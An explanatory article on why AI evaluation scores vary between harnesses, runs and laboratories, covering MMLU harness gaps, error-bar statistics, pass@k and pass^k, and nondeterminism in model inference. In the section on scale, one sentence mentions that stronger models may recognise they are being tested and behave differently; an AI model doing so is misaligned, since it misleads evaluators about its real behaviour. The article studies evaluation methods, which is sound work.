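# Reproducibility and scalability of AI evaluations

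## What an evaluation measures, and what it means to repeat one

An AI evaluation gives tasks to a model, or to an agent that runs on one, and scores what it does. Most evaluations of language models use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers reuse to compare models. The result is usually a single percentage. It depends on the model, the wording of the prompts, the software that runs the test, the servers that host the model and the scoring method, though readers tend to take it as a property of the model. Two laboratories can therefore test the same model on the same benchmark and publish different numbers.

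A well-known case from 2023 involves the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Users noticed that Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored far lower there on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, than in Meta's own paper. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user got close to Meta's figure by running the test with other software. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* then compared several models' scores on three versions of the test. Each version had its own harness, the software that sends questions to a model, collects the answers and marks them. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with HELM, a harness from Stanford, and 48.8% with the one the leaderboard used, the LM Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI.

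| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The questions were the same, and the prompts differed only in small ways. For example, EleutherAI's harness left out an opening line that named the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and took the highest as the answer. HELM had the model write out its answer and gave the point only for the correct letter. A model could rank the right letter above the other three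 and still lose the point under HELM, because some irrelevant word was more probable than any of them.

EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each full answer, letter and text together, by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities, so an answer's length affected its score. If one option has five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, the short option scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and the long one scores 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The short option wins, although each token in the long one is more probable. Dividing each sum of logarithms by the number of tokens would reverse the result, so whoever writes the harness also has to choose whether to do that.

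No fixed correction converts one column of the table into another. Moving from the original code to EleutherAI's harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX 20B's by seven. GPT-NeoX, the weaker model, probably gained because it could not link a letter to the answer it stood for (its 26% on the original code is close to the 25% expected from guessing) but did somewhat better when the harness compared the answers themselves. A bug may also have lowered LLaMA's score. In another thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user blamed a fault in how the harness split text into tokens and estimated that a later version would raise LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their harness to match the original code.

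The problem persisted after the fix. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside researchers who measured 65.22% on MMLU where Google's Gemini paper had reported 71.8%, and criticizes developers for often publishing too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them.

### From question to score

MMLU is a simple test, and newer tests have more parts that can vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, went through these parts using GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each question goes through roughly the following steps.

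A multiple-choice evaluation starts with its items, each a question with four options. The wording is fixed, but evaluators do not always run every item. OpenAI tested two of its models on 477 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could not get the rest to work on its infrastructure.

The harness then wraps the item in a prompt template. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries and found four different templates for GPQA-Diamond. One ends with a request to think step by step, another specifies the exact format of the response's last line, and some put a general instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant", before the question.

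Inference settings control how the model produces its output. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and its default in these libraries was 0, 0.5 or 1. Output can vary even at temperature zero, because a busy server processes requests in batches and the batching can change the output. Evaluators also set a limit on the length of the output and, for models that reason before they answer, a level of reasoning effort.

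The request goes to a provider, the company or server that runs the model. Providers of the same open model may compress it differently or set different limits on output length. Epoch AI found that some cut answers off below their advertised limit and others returned empty responses. In one case the reasoning setting was lost between an intermediary service and the provider, so low, medium and high effort performed the same. If the harness marks a missing answer as wrong, a server fault lowers the model's score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) treats the means of access, the settings and the computing budget as part of the description of what an evaluator tested, along with the model's name and version.

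Evaluating an agent also requires a scaffold and an environment. The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop of steps. The environment is where the agent works, such as a virtual computer or a copy of a website. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up an agent benchmark.

The evaluator then has to score the answer. For GPQA-Diamond, a short program searches the output for an answer letter. Programming benchmarks run the agent's code against a set of tests. For free text, many evaluators use a model grader, a second language model that scores the output of the first. Even a standard metric can be calculated in more than one way. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is calculated by dividing the total prediction error by the length of the text and taking the exponential of the result.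 *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same total error gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 if length is counted in tokens and 8.79 if it is counted in words.

The last step, aggregation, turns marks on single items into one score. If a model gets 90% on a subject with 100 questions and 50% on a subject with 300, the average of the two subject scores is 70%, but the share of all questions answered correctly is 60%. The forum user ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, found that averaging the subject scores did not yield the leaderboard's overall MMLU figure, and learned that Hugging Face processed the results further with its own code. When a model attempts a task several times, evaluators must also choose how to combine the results. If a model solves a task 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of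 three succeeds (pass@3) is 94%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 22%. Pass@3 might interest someone who worries about what an attacker could achieve with many tries, and pass^3 someone who wants to hand the task over without checking the result.

### Four questions about a repeated result

When people ask whether a result "holds up", they may mean quite different things.

An evaluation result is repeatable if the same team would get the same score again with the same set-up. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines repeatability in similar terms, borrowed from the science of measurement. A result is reproducible if a different team would get the same score by following the same described procedure.

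Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Under the definitions in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a second team reproduces a computational result by using the original team's materials, and replicates it by building everything anew. Until that year, the ACM had used the two terms the other way round. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) notes that research communities contradict each other and mostly treats the terms as synonyms. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), reproducibility means that a model gives consistent answers when the question is reworded, not that different laboratories get the same result. GPT-5 scored higher on this measure (0.962 out of 1) than on repeatability (0.932).

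A second team can follow a procedure only if the first team has described it. Meta had used undisclosed custom prompts for LLaMA, according to the users who first looked into the gap. Such omissions are still normal. In the more than 200,000 results that Batzner and colleagues had gathered by May 2026, the platform that ran the model was missing or unknown in 98% of entries.

Often the exact score matters less than the conclusion someone draws from it, and scores can change while the conclusion stays the same. In the table above, LLaMA 65B beats LLaMA 30B under all three versions of the test, so a person choosing between those two could have used any of them. The version does matter when choosing between LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B, because Falcon wins under EleutherAI's harness and loses under the other two. Whether a conclusion holds also depends on how broadly it is meant to apply. NIST's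 *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions while the statistical evidence for a difference across the wider population remains too weak.

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where the thing of interest, such as a personality trait, cannot be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks construct validity down into several checks, including whether the tasks cover all important aspects of the ability, whether scores predict later performance, and whether they correlate with tests of similar abilities but not with tests of unrelated ones.

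A test can give the same result every time without measuring what it is meant to measure. τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent plays a customer service worker, and its airline section has 50 tasks. Some are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the right response is to refuse. The scoring program counts these as passed if the booking database is the same at the end as at the start. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that always returns an empty response. It passed 19 of the 50 tasks (38%), while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Every laboratory that runs the empty agent on that version will get the same 38%, but the score does not measure skill at customer service. Other researchers have since found further errors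 in the airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, and Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page now lists a cleaned version with 26 of the original 50.

A benchmark can have a validity problem without having an identifiable bug. BBQ, for example, is a widely used test of social bias, but it may be measuring reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembles their ranking on reasoning tests more than their ranking on other bias tests. More runs or better documentation would not reveal this problem, because the scores could be entirely stable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes reliability as necessary but insufficient for validity. It is necessary because a score that varies widely from run to run cannot be a good measure of anything.

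### Three kinds of scale

An evaluation method is scalable if it keeps giving useful scores as the thing under test grows, which can happen in at least three ways.

As models get stronger, a benchmark can saturate, meaning that the best models answer nearly everything correctly and it no longer separates them. Stronger models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as unclear how reliably future systems could do this when the test is well designed.

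Evaluation tasks are getting longer and more open-ended. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, but the code, edited files or report that a long task produces can be right in many ways, so an automatic check may pass bad work or fail good work. Long tasks can also stop working over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had broken because the live websites they relied on had changed.

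People are using models in more languages, professions and kinds of product. An evaluation method that works in one setting may fail in another that requires a different mix of abilities. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) raises this concern about benchmarks translated from English, which may not test the same things as an exam written in the local language. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that automated tests in controlled conditions often overestimate how useful a system will be in practice.

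Automation is the usual response to this growth. However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document cautions that automating pushes evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score, which may only be a proxy for what they care about. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, connects government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It wrote the document for independent evaluators.

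Developers use evaluation scores to steer their work and to market new models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. These buyers mostly need the ranking of models to stay the same when the evaluation is repeated and to hold for their own use. Regulators need more than a ranking. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) explains that benchmarks help to decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act. A 15-point difference between two harnesses could change how the same model is classified. The code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for reproducibility and for internal and external validity.

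## Statistical theory: how certain a score can be

Luck affects scores even when two laboratories use identical set-ups. The benchmark's writers could have chosen other questions of the same kind, and a model whose output is partly random could have answered the same questions differently. Statisticians have long had formulas for the size of these effects, but AI evaluators seldom used them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the formulas for language models and notes that developers usually print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

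### The standard error of a score

The basic formula treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. Suppose a model would get a share p of that population right. A single question then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1−p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², and this simplifies to p(1−p). If the n questions are independent, the variance of the number of correct answers is n times as large. Dividing that number by n to get an accuracy divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1−p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

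SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

GPQA-Diamond, the science test from the previous section, has 198 questions. If a model gets 77% of them right, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.9 points, on either side, from roughly 71% to 83%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true accuracy. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

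### Comparing two models

Most readers want to know which of two models is better. If each model answers its own sample of questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. For two models that score near 77% on 198 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only if one model leads by more than 8 points.

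A benchmark's designers can turn this calculation around and ask how many questions they need. The answer depends on the smallest difference they want to detect (δ), how often they will accept a false alarm, and how often they want to catch a real difference, which statisticians call power. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1−p) / δ²

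where 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a 3-point difference at 77% accuracy takes about 3,100 questions per model, nearly 16 times as many as GPQA-Diamond has.

Evaluators need fewer questions if they give both models the same ones and analyze the difference on each. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out. If the correlation between the two models' results is r, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1−r. At a correlation of 0.5, about 1,500 questions are enough to detect the 3-point difference.

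A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which is what the formula gives for r = 0.5. A reader can therefore roughly judge a published comparison without extra data. On GPQA-Diamond, a lead of less than about 6 points could easily be chance.

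Miller uses two fictional models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", to show how this changes a conclusion. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a multilingual maths test. Only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant in the paired analysis, even though Dreadnought looks like the better model because it wins two of the three tests, by larger margins. The analysis requires both models' results on every question, which a leaderboard that shows only totals doesn't provide.

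### Related questions

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of questions about the same passage, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average. The evaluator then adds up these products, divides by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If a model tends to get a passage's questions all right or all wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For Anthropic's models, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has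 250 problems, each in ten languages, and rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

Clustering matters even more when evaluators save money by running only part of a benchmark. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small maths model on sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school maths problem, made by changing the details in a template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one set to the next when the problems came from 100 different templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. The ordinary formula gave nearly the same error bar in both cases, and with ten templates its 95% interval contained the right value only 51% of the time.

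A textbook formula from survey research predicts most of this. If each source supplies m questions and the correlation between questions from the same source is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m−1)ρ. Here ρ was 0.74, so ten versions per template multiply the standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 code repositories, the correlation was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories rather than the whole set raised the typical variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

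Clustered methods need many clusters. If all 40 tasks come from one repository, the results don't show how much repositories differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other systems' published results on the same benchmark. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten for planning the evaluation of a typical new system.

### Variance between questions and between attempts

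The variance p(1−p) has two parts. Some of it exists because questions differ in difficulty, so a model has a high chance of success on some and a low chance on others. The rest exists because a model may pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an evaluator runs each question K times and averages the results, the squared standard error becomes

SE² = (variance between questions + variance between attempts / K) / n

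More attempts per question therefore reduce only the second part, the variance between attempts. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between attempts is 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains, and only adding questions reduces its effect on the score.

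How much precision repeated runs add depends on the model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. By the basic formula, one attempt per task would have given a standard error of about 2.1 points, and 20 attempts reduced it only to 1.9, because Claude mostly passed or failed the same tasks every time. For Qwen3.8-27B, a less consistent open model, the standard error fell further, from about 2.2 points to 1.6.

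Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the total scores as their error bar, which can also mislead. The spread reflects only the variance between attempts, so a model that always gives the same answers would have an error bar of zero, however few questions the benchmark has. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, for confidence intervals of this kind.

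More attempts are worth more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variance between questions. Wang's estimates for HumanEval show the smallest difference that would be statistically significant between two typical models:

| Method | One answer per question | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

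Miller's power formula gives a similar picture for a test with 198 questions. With ten answers per question instead of one, the smallest difference that evaluators can detect with 80% power falls from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Miller's arithmetic contains a slip. The stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the paired difference in difficulty, not 1/9, so the figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8. The same slip affects Miller's often useful benchmark size of 969 questions for detecting a 3-point difference when answers involve no randomness, which should be about 730.)

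If the model answers with a single letter and the evaluator can see its token probabilities, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct letter as the score. This removes the variance between attempts without repeated runs. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely answer, also removes that variance, but Miller advises against it. On a true/false test with success chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, zero temperature turns every question into a certain pass or a certain fail. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and further runs can't reduce it.

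### Pass@k and pass^k

An average over attempts doesn't show whether a model is consistent. Two measures that do are pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. The gap between them widens as k grows. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%, while its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

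*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, made pass@k common. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Repeated attempts are a reasonable way to write code if tests can show which program works. But a customer service agent usually gets one chance with each customer, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for this kind of work.

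Evaluators shouldn't estimate either measure by putting the observed success rate into the formulas above, because the result is biased when there are few attempts. Chen and colleagues instead run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success. Yao and colleagues do the same for groups that contain only successes:

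pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine out of ten attempts at a task. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average because the true success rate is uncertain.

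The formulas also assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. An agent that has already cancelled an order can't cancel it again, so the evaluator has to reset the environment between attempts.

A benchmark's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^k. The 43% figure holds only if every task has a 90% success rate. If an agent always completes nine tenths of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. Real models fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% per attempt on the business tasks. If it had that same chance on every task, its pass^20 would be close to zero, but it was 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7% per attempt, with a pass^20 of 10.9% and a pass@20 of 89.4%. The two models are therefore 14.8 points apart on average success rate but 36.6 points apart on pass^20, which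 is the more relevant measure for a buyer who wants an agent to work unsupervised.

### NIST's statistical models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions ("benchmark accuracy") from accuracy on the wider population of questions ("generalized accuracy"). It shows that evaluators often don't say which one they are estimating. The error bar for generalized accuracy is larger because it also includes the variance between questions. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

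The report also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation.

1. The evaluator records whether each model answered each question correctly on each attempt.
2. The statistical model works with log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so 50% becomes 0 and 77% becomes about 1.2. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so adding effects together can never produce a probability above 100%.
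3. Each AI model gets an ability and each question gets a difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.2 has a 77% chance on an average question, about 55% on a question with a difficulty of 1, and about 90% on one with a difficulty of −1.
4. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. The model is "mixed" because it combines these random effects with fixed ones, such as the abilities of the AI models under test.
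5. Software finds the abilities, and the spread of difficulties, that best fit the recorded answers.
6. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages a model's chance of success over the whole curve of difficulties, including questions that nobody has written.

Keller and colleagues tried this approach on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual version of MMLU). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same accuracies as simple averaging, with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but a badly chosen statistical model could produce intervals that are too narrow.

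The difficulty estimates may be as useful as the intervals. NIST reports that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and language models, or the writers' labels are unreliable.

The method also separates the two kinds of variance for each task. Some of the models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin questions, the models tended to get the same result each time they tried a question, but some questions were much harder than others. The fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models answered them less consistently. More runs would therefore improve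 the estimate more for the fallacies than for the penguins.

Britain's AI Security Institute has developed a similar framework, HiBayES, for data with several levels, such as attempts within questions within subject areas. The institute argues that conventional methods can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do because they don't track uncertainty at each level.

### The dispute over small samples

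Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller considers the approximation good enough for any benchmark with many questions. But many new benchmarks are small, because hard tasks are expensive to write and run. MLE-bench, which tests machine learning skills, has 75 tasks, and a round of the AIME maths competition has 15.

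Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that scores need error bars but argue that evaluators should calculate them differently when they have fewer than a few hundred questions. The usual formula fails most clearly at the ends of the scale. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, p(1−p) is zero and so is the error bar, even though 20 questions can't prove that the model is perfect. The same happens if a model misbehaves in none of 100 safety tests. At scores close to 0% or 100%, the interval can extend below 0% or above 100%.

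Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations, with known true accuracies and between 3 and 100 questions each, to see how often the intervals fail in less extreme cases. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators get by repeatedly resampling their results, also fell short of 95%.

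Two alternatives did well. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. It calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, updates on the results and keeps the middle 95% of the updated distribution. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%. For zero failures in 100 safety tests, the Wilson upper limit for the true failure rate is 3.7%.

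The main simulations draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which could favour that method. Bowyer and colleagues also tested cases where the assumption was wrong, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones. They accept that the standard method works with thousands of questions, but argue that nobody knows in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks.

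For a single score in the middle of the range, Wilson's interval differs little from the standard one. At 77% on 198 questions, Wilson's runs from 70.7% to 82.3% and the standard one from 71.1% to 82.9%. The choice matters much more for tiny benchmarks, scores near 0% or 100%, and clustered questions, where Miller's correction failed in small simulated samples. On real benchmarks, Qiu found that methods that resampled whole clusters also did badly when there were few clusters. Wilson's formula wouldn't fix this because it assumes independent questions, so evaluators would need a model of the clusters or data from earlier evaluations.

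### What error bars leave out

None of these intervals accounts for changes in the test set-up. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of LLaMA 65B's score was about 0.4 points, yet two harnesses gave results 15 points apart. Each error bar measured only chance variation within one procedure. An error bar can include differences between laboratories only if several laboratories run the test.

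Evaluators can include some set-up choices in a statistical model if they vary those choices deliberately. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did this for scaffolds, using about 30,000 attempts by AI agents on 22 benchmarks. Their mixed model has a term for how well each AI model suits each scaffold. Adding tasks doesn't shrink that term, just as adding attempts doesn't shrink the variance between questions. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same under new conditions of the same kind. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.93. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84, and even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised these figures by no more than about 0.1.

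Faulty questions shift a score in one direction instead of adding noise. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 95%, however many times the test is run. The empty agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks would get a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 51%. That interval is calculated correctly, but the score is meaningless. Difficulty estimates like NIST's can flag suspicious questions, but someone then has to read each one to work out whether the question or the model is at fault.

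## Repeated runs of the same evaluation

The same prompt often produces different text at temperature zero, even when one team sends it to the same model on the same day. The text should always be the same, because at temperature zero a model always picks the most probable token.

### Why temperature zero isn't deterministic

The cause starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab shuffled and summed a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different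 results.

A language model calculates many long sums for every token, and the software that runs it fixes the order of the additions for any given input. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time, showing that the order did not change. Engineers had commonly blamed GPUs for differences between runs, because the order would vary if each of a GPU's many cores added its part of a sum as soon as it finished.

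The order of the additions depends on how many users' requests the server has grouped into one batch. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum between several cores and then combines their subtotals. A sum that one core would calculate as ((a+b)+c)+d becomes (a+b)+(c+d). The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which an evaluator can't see or control.

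These rounding differences usually change nothing, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable, because a tiny error can then change which one ranks higher. The model bases each new token on all the earlier ones, so a single changed token can alter the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

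Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *LLM-42* when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost nothing in common. Longer answers are more likely to diverge at some point. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer.

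### The cost of identical outputs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant parts of the software so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this "batch-invariant" software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new software is slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the new version, or 42 after the company improved one component. SGLang, a widely used program for running open models, adopted the method within weeks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

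Later researchers measured larger slowdowns and looked for faster methods. Gond and colleagues used SGLang to batch one request that needed a repeatable answer with ten that did not. The whole batch had to use the slower software and produced about 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 when none of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer. Their own system generates text the fast way and then rechecks recent tokens in fixed-size blocks. If it finds a mismatch, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

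*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) instead processes each prompt separately, then pads the batches with dummy entries so that every batch has the same size while the model writes its answers. This was 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant software, which cut output by as much as 74% in the paper's tests.

None of these methods guarantees that two laboratories will get the same outputs. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical results only when the hardware, software, number format and division of work between chips are all the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the type and number of GPUs can also change a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues' method helps a team repeat its own runs, which is useful for finding bugs, but a second team with different chips may still get different text. Evaluators who test a model through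 a company's servers can't install the method. Identical outputs also don't make a score more accurate, because a question that the model would sometimes pass and sometimes fail just gets the same result every time.

### Hosted models at deterministic settings

Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs. They ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, using the providers' servers and settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of the same task. The variation was typically smaller, but no model gave the same outputs or the same accuracy every time on all the tasks.

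They also report a gap of up to 70% between the "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. This figure makes sense if the best case counts every question the model got right in at least one of the ten runs, and the worst case counts only those it got right in all ten. If so, on at least one task the model switched between right and wrong answers on most of the questions, while its total score changed far less. Zhao and colleagues describe the figure as a gap between observed runs, but that can't be right if whole runs differed by at most 15%.

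*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) tested 26 small and medium-sized models on general knowledge and medical questions, asking each question ten times. Each model's total accuracy was very similar across the ten repetitions, but the small models answered only about 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. Gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer any particular question the same way in another run.

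### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

Chance has more opportunities to affect an agent's result, because agents take many steps and often depend on outside tools. LiveMCPBench tests how well agents use such tools on 95 tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of the whole benchmark with the same set-up. The worst run passed 55 tasks (57.9%) and the best passed 73 (76.8%). The average was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

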